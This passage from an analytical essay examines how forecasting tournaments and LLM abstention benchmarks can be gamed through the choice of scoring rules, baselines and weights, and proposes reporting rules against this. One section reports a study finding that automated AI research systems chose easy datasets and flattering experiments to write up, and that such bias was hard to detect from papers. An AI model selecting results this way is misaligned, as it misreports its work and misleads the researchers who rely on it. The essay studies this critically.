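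The benchmark also fills in missing forecasts with 50%, and an entrant must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard. If a system had a Brier score of 0.06 on the questions it answered and missed 5% of them, the filled-in forecasts would raise its average by about 0.0095. That is more than the gap of about 0.0047 on market questions between the superforecasters and Cassi, the top AI system, in August 2026.

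In March 2026 the headline number changed again, to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. The ranking stayed the same, because a lower Brier score always means a higher index. However, the projected date for models to catch up with superforecasters, based on a straight-line trend, moved from March to May 2027, purely because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

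The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation of specialists, introduced the index as a headline score to make a proper score easier to read. The institute wrote that the index was also strictly proper, but published a correction after a reader noticed that it isn't. On a single question, the index depends on the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who is 70% sure gets the best expected score by saying 100%. Over hundreds of questions the distortion is small, because the average Brier score varies little by chance.

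Index figures from different months also aren't comparable, because everyone's index moves with the average difficulty in the formula. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the average difficulty, which rose by 37% as more questions resolved.

Those months mattered because the ranking was in dispute. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed to the superforecasters' "commanding lead" on market questions, 80.3 against 75.8. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi now ranked above them on those questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the humans had forecast once, two years earlier and largely alone, while AI developers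 kept improving their systems. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute had also listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and said that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, would directly address the age of the human forecasts.

The market questions may also partly measure whether entrants copy the market's price. Entrants on the main leaderboard see the price from ten days before the deadline. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price on every question would have earned an index of 70.9 in August 2026. About three quarters of the leaderboard scored no better than this baseline, while superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it and Cassi 5.7.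 An entrant that copies the price does not formally abstain, but it gives users no new information, and they can't see this on a leaderboard that omits the baseline.

### When only first place pays

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in a forecaster who wants the best expected score. A prize for first place changes her aim to finishing ahead of everyone else. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the better score on this single question wins the prize.

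1. If both say 60%, they tie, and each has an even chance of the prize.
2. If one says 61% instead, she has the better score whenever the event happens, so she wins 60% of the time.
3. Her rival can reply with 62%, and the same reasoning carries them both up to 100%.
4. At 100%, neither gains by backing down. Anyone who says less wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 40% chance, which is worse than the even chance from a tie.

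Both forecasters now say 100% about something they consider 60% likely, and their expected Brier score has worsened from 0.24 to 0.40. With more rivals, a forecaster can sometimes improve their chance of winning by forecasting against their own belief. If 31 forecasters all say 100%, each has about a 3% chance of the prize, but one who switches to 0% wins it outright 40% of the time. Sempere and Lawsen credit Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 paper on competition among forecasters with a proof for the two-forecaster case.

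Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments to see how large the effect could be. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution behind each question competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer, and 17.3% when she distorted two. These gains are probably a little too high, because they come from the best of many distortions tried on a limited number of simulations. In another set-up, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled ones who got lucky. The effect weakens with more questions, and distorting one answer helped much less when there were about ten numerical questions.

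The same pressure can make an abstention threshold ineffective. For example, a team might be one point behind a rival with two questions left, under a rule with L = 1. If it has a 40% chance of being right on each, abstaining on both maximises its expected score but guarantees that it loses. If it answers both, its expected score falls by 0.4 points, but it has a 16% chance of winning.

The usual remedy is to hand out the prize by lottery. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that a better score should earn more tickets instead of a guaranteed place. The details matter, because simply dividing each entrant's tickets by the total lets her report affect the total as well. One version that avoids this works with n entrants and a proper score that runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

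chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n

The chances add up to 1 and none is negative. An entrant can't affect the others' scores, so she gets the best chance by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes. But skill barely helps. Among 31 entrants, someone who scores 0.95 while the others average 0.85 has a 3.5% chance, compared with 3.2% for everyone in an equal draw. Witkowski and colleagues, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), address this by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's small advantage then builds up over many questions, provided the questions are independent.

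Metaculus uses a simpler rule. Since March 2024 it has divided each tournament's prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. The expected value of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so entrants still gain a little from taking risks, and the gain depends on the number of questions. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, averaged 18.9 points per question with a standard deviation of about 32. For a bot like that, variance would account for about 74% of the expected square on one question, 36% on five and 1% on 288. Metaculus accordingly calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The rule is not essentially proper in a short tournament or one in which many questions depend on the same election.

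### Rules that everyone knew were flawed

ACE, a forecasting programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015, had most of the safeguards one could want. Several university teams forecast the same events, and IARPA set the criteria in advance and didn't compete. But the score had a flaw that Sempere and Lawsen later found on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

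The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question was actually open. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister resigns within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the minister resigns, those two weeks are the question's whole life and get full weight. If not, they get a weight of 2/52. A forecaster who says q for two weeks and zero afterwards expects a penalty of:

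0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% minimises her expected penalty by reporting about 74%, which cuts the penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. Weighting each day by the planned length of the question solves this, as Metaculus already did.

Good Judgment, whose team won the programme, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to IARPA at the time and that the other participants had voted not to correct it. Publishing a rule before entry lets competitors find its faults but gives them no reason to want those faults fixed. Sempere and Lawsen don't think the flaw decided the result. They put the possible advantage at 10% to 20%, while Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters had been 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

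Sempere and Lawsen listed other problems in 2021, and Metaculus has since dealt with several. Its old points system let people climb the rankings by copying the community's forecast on every question. Many tournaments now hide that forecast for an initial period, and some give that period extra weight. Metaculus credits Sempere with suggesting the peer score. Anyone competing for money still has a reason to keep useful information private, and a better formula for individual accuracy can't remove that incentive.

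A scoring rule can also change after people have entered. ForecastBench replaced its ranking score in 2025, more than a year after the superforecasters gave their answers. The superforecasters couldn't have adapted to the new rule, and its designers could see how the existing entrants would fare under it. The change was justified because the old score couldn't be used to compare entrants who had answered different questions. Entrants to the CRAG contests, by contrast, could prepare for a fixed rule.

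Metaculus competes in its own tournaments for bots. In spring 2026 it ran 62 of the 173 entrants, to compare language models given the same prompt. Its bots can't win prize money, though one of them came first in early 2025. They also affect everyone else's scores, because a peer score measures a forecaster against the other entrants. If the organiser's bots were weak enough to raise each rival's peer score by 5 points per question, a rival that answered all 297 questions would gain 1,485 points and one that answered 51 would gain 255. Rivals that answered the same questions would keep their order, but a rival would give up 5 more points by skipping a question. Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster could do this deliberately, by opening puppet accounts and using them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Nothing suggests that Metaculus chose its bots for this effect.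 An organiser could avoid the issue by leaving its own entries out of the peer average.

ForecastBench lost the safeguard of a common set of questions, and authors can also choose to give it up. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, describes a set of 322 questions that leaves out sports and weather markets, alongside an established set of 498. Both are reasonable tests, but they could favour different systems.

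Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters on a common set of questions, which numbered 99 in spring 2026. It chose the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so no bot could be selected because of luck on the 99. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, well within the margin of error. Yet nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot on those questions, so reporting the results for individuals instead of teams would have given quite a different impression.

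The make-up of the bot team matters even more. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Someone who wanted to show that humans were still far ahead could have pooled every bot and justified this as the fairest sample of the field.

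## Authors who evaluate their own methods

In a research paper on abstention, the same team tends to build a new method, choose the score, set up the methods it is compared with and report the results. Forecasting tournaments, by contrast, usually have organisers who write the rules and separate entrants who compete under them. Even honest researchers can end up favouring their own method when they make every choice and know which method they hope will win.

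### A rival that can't abstain

The easiest opponent for an abstaining system is one that has to answer everything. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a system that stops reasoning once it is certain enough of an answer, and abstains if its certainty stays below a cut-off, usually 99%. The baseline reasons up to a fixed limit and then answers every question. The authors ran both on 30 competition mathematics problems, 64 times for each model. The average counts follow from their published scores:

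| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4, baseline | 22.2 | 7.8 | 0 | 14.3 |
| Phi 4, new method | 21.4 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B, baseline | 14.3 | 15.7 | 0 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek 14B, new method | 14.0 | 14.8 | 1.3 | −0.8 |

The method raises both scores, but unlike the baseline, it can stop early and abstain. Stopping early saves computing time, while the higher scores come from abstaining. A baseline that reasoned to the limit and then abstained whenever it was less than 99% certain might have gained just as much. The published comparison leaves that baseline out, so readers can't tell whether stopping early, the new part of the method, contributed anything to the scores.

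It also leaves out the always-abstain baseline, which scores 0, higher than both DeepSeek 14B systems in the table. The authors report an improvement of 0.59 points, but answering "I don't know" all 30 times would have improved the score by 1.38 points.

The certainty signal seems useful. About 83% of the Phi 4 answers that the method withheld were wrong, compared with 26% of the baseline's answers. Abstaining at random would have lowered Phi 4's score.

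The authors also list the method's best score at any stopping point. For DeepSeek 14B at L = 1, this was 6.9, after 11,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), far better than the −0.8 near the limit. But nobody could have found that stopping point without the answer key. To their credit, the authors keep this figure in a separate column and don't use it for the comparison with the baseline.

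### Training on the score

*Honesty over Accuracy* trains models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus the penalty for an error, then evaluates them with the same formula. One rival was a model trained in the style of Damani and colleagues, whose reward combines correctness with the Brier score of a stated confidence. The authors applied a threshold to that confidence to decide when the rival should answer. Their own models matched it when errors carried no penalty and scored higher at every positive penalty tested, particularly the high ones.

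That result is real, but the rival model was trained for a different score. Comparing Brier scores would have put the authors' own models at a disadvantage, because those models don't output a confidence.

The obvious defence is that people should train a system for what they want from it. If a wrong answer does a company five times as much harm as a right one does good, the company should both train and judge the system at L = 5. A good result on some other score is no use to it. I find no fault in this defence when the buyer knows how much good and harm the answers do.

 

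A gain under a scoring rule is limited evidence that a method makes models better at recognising what they don't know, because a model can also gain by learning how often the rule rewards an answer.

Training on a score doesn't guarantee the best result on it. On the logic puzzles, the copy trained at a penalty of 20 learned to decline everything, so it scored lower than the copy trained at 10 when both were evaluated at 20. On competition mathematics, the copy trained at the evaluation penalty scored highest at three of the five penalties.

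### Replacing a faulty formula

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, introduce a training method and a new score together. Their models give an answer and then say "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. The new score replaces the Reliability Score, which several earlier papers had used. With C for the correct share and W for the wrong share, the older formula is:

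Reliability Score = coverage × (1 − W) + (1 − coverage) × C

This simplifies to 2C + W − coverage². Adding an answer with probability p of being right raises the score, on average, when p is greater than 2 × coverage − 1. At 75% coverage the threshold is 50%, which seems reasonable. Below 50% coverage the threshold is negative, so even an answer certain to be wrong raises the score. An and Xu prove an equivalent result and rightly consider this a serious flaw.

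They illustrate it with a test containing only unanswerable questions. A model that declines all of them gets a Reliability Score of 0, while a model that declines half and answers the other half wrongly gets 0.25. They report that their own score gives the first model 1 and the second 0.67.

Those two figures don't come from the full formula. An and Xu first sort the questions by whether the model could answer them before training. They then calculate two F1 scores. The score for answering is high if the model still answers the known questions correctly and gives few wrong answers. The score for abstaining is high if it declines the unknown questions and few others. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. If there are no answerable questions, the reckless model's F1 score for answering is 0, and so is its final score. The perfect abstainer's F1 score for answering is zero divided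 by zero, which is undefined.

An and Xu got 1 and 0.67 by using only the abstaining half of their score. That is a sensible fix, but it could also be applied to the Reliability Score. The truthfulness half of that score, the share of questions without a false answer, gives 1 to the perfect abstainer and 0.5 to the reckless model. So the example exposes a flaw in the old score but doesn't show that the new one is any better in this case.

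The new score also creates a perverse incentive. Suppose a model knew the answers to 60 of 100 questions before training. After training, it answers 50 of those correctly and declines the other 10. Of the 40 it didn't know, it declines 20 and gets 20 wrong.

| The 10 known questions it didn't get right | Final score |
|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.656 |
| Wrong answers | 0.690 |

Replacing ten abstentions with ten false statements improves the score whenever the model's correct answers to known questions outnumber its abstentions on unknown ones. The published results imply that this condition held for An and Xu's Llama model on TriviaQA.

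None of this means that they designed the score to make their method win. With both models they used, their method came fourth of seven under their own score on the kind of questions used in training, and first on all three other sets of questions. But they don't report the Reliability Score for any method, so readers can't see whether replacing it changed the order. They also chose how many answers to sample during training partly from results on TriviaQA, one of the three sets where their method came first.

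### A weighted total

A composite score gives its author another set of numbers to choose. Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, tests whether models can tell what is visible in a photograph, and lets them abstain. The total combines four measures with fixed weights:

| Measure | Weight | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with partial credit for abstaining | 70% | 0.769 | 0.760 |
| Correct response to a small change in the photo or question | 15% | 0.847 | 0.765 |
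| Higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones | 10% | 0.144 | 0.394 |
| Questions about what people in the photo know of each other's view | 5% | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| Total | | 0.728 | 0.727 |

Moving one percentage point of weight from the first measure to the third puts Gemini ahead. Weighting the measures equally does the same and also lifts GPT-5 above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last measure has only 21 questions, and one more right answer would add 0.0024 to a model's total, more than the gap between the top two models.

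Still, changing the weights within reason can't make just any model win. GPT-5 finished fourth and could come first only if accuracy counted for about 1% of the total or less, which would be hard to defend in a test of whether models describe photographs correctly.

The accuracy measure has a problem that reweighting can't fix. A right answer earns the model's stated confidence, a wrong one earns nothing and an abstention earns 0.25. A model with probability p of being right that states confidence q expects p × q points, so it does best to say 100% every time. By my arithmetic on the published counts,

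GPT-4o could have raised its total from 0.728 to about 0.735 by reporting complete certainty throughout, even though its stated confidence would then have been useless to users. Under this measure, a model that reports its confidence honestly should answer only when that confidence is above 50%, but one that always reports complete certainty should answer when its actual confidence is above 25%.

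All 300 scored questions have a definite answer, so abstaining is never the right reply. GPT-5 abstained on 78 of them but was the most accurate model when it answered, at 85.1%. A penalty score would put it ahead of GPT-4o once L exceeded about 3.

Tripathi didn't enter a model of his own. He calls the top two models an effective tie, publishes every component of the score so that readers can reweight them, and lists the lack of a sensitivity analysis as a limitation. An author with a model in the table would have been just as free to choose the weights, and would have had more reason to choose ones that favoured that model.

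### How often authors win

Single papers can't show how much authors gain on average. The best evidence comes from computational biology, where researchers have counted.

Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self‐assessment trap*, point out that journals and referees require researchers to compare their own algorithms with others, which makes each team the judge of its own work. In their survey, most papers that reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. In papers that used more than two, most methods were not the best on all of them.

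Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a method has an 80% chance of winning on each metric, and the metrics are independent, it will win on both of two metrics 64% of the time but on all of five only 33% of the time. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that authors pick flattering metrics, but winning on just one or two metrics is weak evidence that a method is better overall.

The Simply Statistics blog post *The self-assessment trap* (2011) describes a series of talks on software for matching short stretches of DNA. Every speaker showed a table that ranked their own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was probably the best of them. This is a useful way to read a biased literature, because speakers have little reason to favour someone else's program.

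Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, surveyed papers that introduced new methods and found that authors often reported their new methods as better than existing ones and never as worse. They describe three sources of over-optimism: researchers may look for a dataset on which their method wins, look for a setting that widens its lead, or, most subtly, gradually fit the method to the datasets they use to develop it.

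New methods should win fairly often, since people build them to improve on old ones. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) found a way to separate this progress from bias. They studied methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of these methods that appeared together in the paper introducing the newer one and again in a later paper whose authors had developed neither, so each pair served as its own control.

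| How often the newer method ranked higher | In its own authors' paper | In neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate comparisons within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

A tie counts as half a win. The neutral figures are above 50%, so the newer methods were somewhat better on average, but their authors' papers reported figures 22 to 30 percentage points higher.

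Buchka and colleagues don't claim much precision. They didn't search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral, and they counted a narrow win the same as a wide one. Because the comparisons overlap, they couldn't calculate confidence intervals. One more loss among the 19 pairs would have lowered the first figure by five points. Even so, those problems alone don't easily explain a gap this large.

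One of their explanations is that authors look for a bug when their new method does badly but accept the result when a competing method does badly. This closely matches the earlier example of the developer who reclassified hedged answers.

None of these surveys covers abstention scores, so the size of the authors' advantage there is unknown. Someone could measure it with Buchka and colleagues' design by collecting pairs of abstention methods, recording which method won in the paper that introduced the newer one, and checking the same pairs in later papers by other people. The gap could be larger than in biology, because an abstention author can also choose the penalty, or smaller, if most authors use the same few formulas. Buchka and colleagues' 22 to 30 points show that the problem can be large, but they aren't an estimate for abstention tests.

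### Winning on purpose

Other researchers have deliberately tried to change a ranking, to find out how much freedom a benchmark's author has. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 datasets. They varied four choices:

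- which datasets to include (9 options)
- which of two performance measures to use
- what to do when a method failed to produce a result (4 options)
- how to combine results across datasets (4 options)

That makes 288 defensible versions of one study. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second. The remaining method, which uses no information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten of the methods also came last or tied for last in at least one version.

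An author wouldn't need to try all 288 combinations. Nießl and colleagues imitated a researcher who starts from the original study's settings and goes through the choices one by one, keeping whichever option helps a favourite method most. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed at most two changes. A reader would see a study that differed from the original in one or two reasonable details.

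The performance measure and the datasets mattered most, and the other choices usually had much less effect once those were fixed. For many methods, a researcher who picked the datasets first could gain nothing more from the other three choices. One method that uses only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the versions, while others reached the top in just a few. A ranking that holds in most versions is therefore much more informative than one that depends on a particular combination of choices.

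An abstention test offers similar choices, but changing the penalty L alone gives an author less freedom than this. As the earlier arithmetic showed, changing L can reverse the order of any two systems only once. Changing the questions or the treatment of hedged answers changes the counts, so that limit no longer applies.

According to Simply Statistics, tweaking the assessment to favour one's own method is widespread in statistics, where researchers often compare methods on simulated data. These comparisons are especially easy to tune because the researcher also generates the data.

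### Private tests on a public leaderboard

When an outside organisation runs the test, a developer loses some of these freedoms but can still choose which system to submit. For example, if a leaderboard ranks models by visitors' votes and allows private testing, a company could test 25 versions of a model there and release only the one that did best.

If the 25 versions are equally good and each score includes some chance error, the top-scoring version will look about two standard errors better than it is. A score based only on fresh votes after the release would remove that advantage, but one that still included the private votes would keep part of it. If the versions differ in quality, the company also ends up with one that visitors like more. That improvement is real, but rivals who can test only one version don't get the same opportunity.

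A developer could test several versions of a model that differ only in how readily they say "I don't know", then submit whichever scores best under the abstention test's published penalty. This would raise the score without making the model any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

### Automated researchers

AI systems now carry out research too, and they choose benchmarks and metrics. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two such systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, make self-serving choices. They invented a task that neither system could have seen before and built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty for it. They gave the datasets meaningless names and asked each system to pick four.

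When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the datasets. Without those scores, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory's choices did not depend on difficulty. It chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered.

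A preference for easy datasets isn't quite the same as a preference for winning. Accuracy on an easy dataset is high, but the previous best score is also high and so harder to beat. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system favoured datasets where its own method did well.

They also looked for selective use of metrics. They defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, then added wrong labels that lowered one more than the other. Neither system deliberately reported only the more flattering version. But the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones the systems used, and the systems sometimes replaced the requested metrics with others.

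The systems showed the clearest bias when they chose which experiment to write up. The researchers took five finished experiments and reversed only their scores on the final test data, so that the best experiment in development had the worst test score. A careful researcher would choose by the development results and save the test data for a last check. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. An author who tries several penalties and publishes the one that ranks their system first is making the same kind of selection.

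These were 2025 systems, and newer ones may behave differently. Detecting such problems is more likely to remain difficult. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them from the finished paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance, and this rose to 74% when it also had the system's logs and code.

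## Reporting rules that limit the author's advantage

Readers can rarely tell from a finished paper whether its author tuned the scoring rule. Reporting rules make tuning easier to spot by requiring authors to publish material that readers can check, or harder to do by requiring them to commit to choices early.

| Reporting rule | Freedom it limits |
|---|---|
| Publish right, wrong and abstained counts for every system | Showing only the most flattering formula |
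| Plot the score over a range of penalties and mark the crossings | Showing only the most flattering penalty |
| Fix the scoring rule before seeing results | Adjusting the rule to the results |
| Justify the penalty from a named use | Choosing a convenient round number |
| Give every system the same prompt and the same chance to abstain | Handicapping rivals |
| Include always-abstain and never-abstain baselines | Comparing only with something easy to beat |
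| Define abstentions, partial answers and failed runs, and check a second grader | Reclassifying awkward replies |
| Declare interests and let outsiders run or score the test | Making every choice alone |

Each rule leaves a way round it, so an author who follows only one or two of them keeps a good deal of freedom.

### Counts and definitions

Publishing the counts takes little effort and probably does the most good. The re-scored rankings of AA-Omniscience and of the three document-search products were possible only because the authors had published enough figures. Publishing results for each question is better still, because readers can drop faulty questions, try another grader, and properly calculate the chance variation when two systems answered the same questions.

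Testing software can lose the distinction between a wrong answer and no answer by default. *Scoring Policy* explains how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, turns replies into scores. Inspect labels the two cases separately but gives both a value of zero. When it averages repeated runs, it converts the labels to these values by default before calculating the results. An author who keeps only the summary can't penalise wrong answers afterwards.

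Failed runs also affect the score. Suppose a system takes four questions and gets one right and one wrong. On the third the scoring software crashes, and on the fourth the grader's verdict is unreadable. Inspect leaves the last two out, so accuracy is 1/2. If the third question's run had instead failed while the system was still working, the author could have told Inspect to score whatever the system had produced. If that output was wrong, accuracy would be 1/3, and the penalty score at L = 3 would fall from −1 to −1.67 per question. Runs may well fail more often on long, hard questions, so leaving them out can inflate the score of the system that fails most. The author should therefore say beforehand how many retries each system gets and how a final failure is scored.

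Regrading replies sometimes changes a study's conclusions, and nobody can know whether it will without checking. In Moon's study, a second language model agreed with the main grader about which replies were abstentions in 97.5% of cases, and a simple program agreed in 93.8%. Using the program instead of the main grader changed the outcome of two planned tests. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found 40 right answers that their exact-match grader had marked wrong, but correcting them barely changed their main result.

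An author can weaken this check by choosing a second grader that makes the same mistakes as the first. It's safer to have people label a random sample without knowing which system wrote each reply. They should also work without suggested labels, unlike the annotator in Terven and colleagues' study, who had suggestions from ChatGPT.

### The whole range of penalties

If the systems were not told the penalty when they replied, each system's score can be plotted against the penalty as a single straight line. The author should mark where the lines cross and the range of penalties around each crossing where chance could reverse the order, and list the pairs in which one system dominates across all penalties. If the systems state probabilities, a Murphy diagram serves the same purpose.

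An average over penalties can hide a reversal. Terven and colleagues' trained component beat a simpler filter on the NQ-Open questions when they averaged over two thresholds. Their appendix gives each threshold separately:

| Answer threshold | Simple filter | Trained component | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −6.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 85% | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

Scores are in points per 100 questions. An error loses as many points as the threshold (0.85, for example), and a right answer earns one minus the threshold (0.15). At 85% the filter comes out ahead only because it withheld all but one of its 500 answers. The one it released was wrong. The table shows both the reversal and the number of answers released, so readers can see that the reversal means little.

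An author can still choose where the chart begins. If two systems' scores cross at a penalty of L = 0.9, a chart that starts at L = 1 shows one system ahead throughout. Printing the crossing penalty as a number lets readers know about the reversal, even when that penalty lies outside the range the author considers sensible.

### Fixing the rule first

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that people who ask for a forecast should either disclose the scoring function beforehand or say what they want forecast, such as the mean or the median. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The statistician knows the process behind the values and forecasts the true mean each day. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Lower scores are better:

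| | Squared error | Absolute error | Error ÷ outcome | Error ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Statistician who knows the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three, the pessimist wins on two measures and the optimist on one, although neither looks at any data. The statistician who knows the measure in advance can adapt to it and does at least as well as everyone else on all four measures. This is a strong argument for telling entrants the rule.

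Announcing a scoring rule early doesn't make it a good one. To score 1.00 in the third column, the informed statistician forecasts practically zero every day, because overestimating a tiny outcome produces an enormous relative error. An abstention test with L = 100 would similarly reward entrants for declining almost everything.

The author also has to commit to an exact formula. A plan that promises only "a proper scoring rule" leaves the author free to choose the winner later, because such rules can rank the same entrants differently, as Patton described and *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) also notes. If a test uses several rules, Gneiting wants entrants to be able to submit a separate forecast for each. In an abstention test that states its penalty, this means a separate run at every penalty.

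Setting the rule early does little to limit the advantage of an author who already knows how the systems behave. Pilots can give authors that knowledge, as they did for CustomGPT.ai and Moon. The best protection is to justify the penalty with a reason from outside the author's own work.

### A penalty with a reason

Medicine has a procedure for finding such a reason. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, recommend that researchers who don't know the exact threshold average over a stated range. They set the range using the reasoning of decision curve analysis. A threshold is too low if the harm of treating people at that risk would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would demand that much certainty before acting. For a question-answering system, the author would set the lower end of the range at the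 confidence below which nobody would want an answer, and the upper end at the confidence above which nobody would refuse one.

For a range from a to b, their method for stated probabilities raises every probability below a to a, lowers every probability above b to b, and calculates the Brier score as usual. Subtracting the score that perfect forecasts would get under the same limits, then dividing by the width of the range, gives the average loss up to a constant factor. Neither the subtraction nor the division affects the ranking.

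Ana and Ben from the earlier example each got nine out of ten answers right, Ana at 99% confidence and Ben at 70%. For thresholds between 60% and 80%, Ana's 99% counts as 80% and Ben's 70% stays the same, so Ana wins with a score of 0.100 against Ben's 0.130 (lower is better). For thresholds between 90% and 99%, Ben's 70% counts as 90%, and he wins with 0.090 against Ana's 0.098.

Flores and colleagues tried this on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about the risk at which they should offer a preventive drug, and published standards range from 1.66% to 3%. Over all thresholds, one model had a clearly worse Brier score than the other three (0.0415 against 0.0263). Between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best score, and moderate changes to those limits didn't alter that. The result favours a model that the researchers had adjusted for a 2% threshold, but they took the range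 from medical guidelines, which makes the result much more convincing than if they had chosen the range themselves.

Few machine learning researchers follow such a procedure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Fewer than 15% used proper scoring rules.

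Even a wide range of penalties can favour one system, depending on how the penalties are weighted. Suppose penalties run from 1 to 9, corresponding to thresholds from 50% to 90%, and the replies are fixed. If every penalty gets equal weight, the average score ranks systems exactly as L = 5 does. If every threshold gets equal weight, with scores on the scale that Terven and colleagues use, the average ranks them as L = 2.3 does. An author who knows that two systems cross at L = 3 could therefore put either one first by choosing the weights, without changing the ends of the range. The plan must also state the weights, and the report should still show where the systems cross.

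### Equal terms and two baselines

If a new method may abstain, its rivals should be able to abstain too. Terven and colleagues gave all their answer filters the same candidate answers and adjusted each filter's confidence on the same separate set of questions, so any differences in results must come from how well the filters choose which answers to release. They also tried a simple statistical adjustment that used the same training labels as their own component. It barely improved on the original filter, so access to the labels doesn't explain the component's advantage.

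Giving every system the same prompt is a good start, but the prompt may still suit one system better, as Moon's line about "I abstain" did. An author can exploit this by trying several prompts and keeping the one that suits their own system. Reporting results for two prompts that differ in how they offer abstention makes this harder.

The always-abstain baseline takes only one row in a table. The never-abstain baseline takes an extra run, in which each system has to answer everything, and shows whether the system's decisions about when to abstain improve its score. Authors need both baselines because the penalty, L, makes one of them easy to beat. Almost any system that answers questions beats always abstaining when L is close to zero, and almost any cautious system beats one that always guesses when L is 9.

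### Whether advance plans work

Preregistration means posting a study's plan before collecting the data. The evidence on its effects is mixed and comes from fields that test hypotheses, where researchers look for a fall in the suspiciously high share of positive results.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they didn't have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found that preregistration alone made no meaningful difference to p-hacking, but that preregistered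 studies with a complete analysis plan had significantly less of it.

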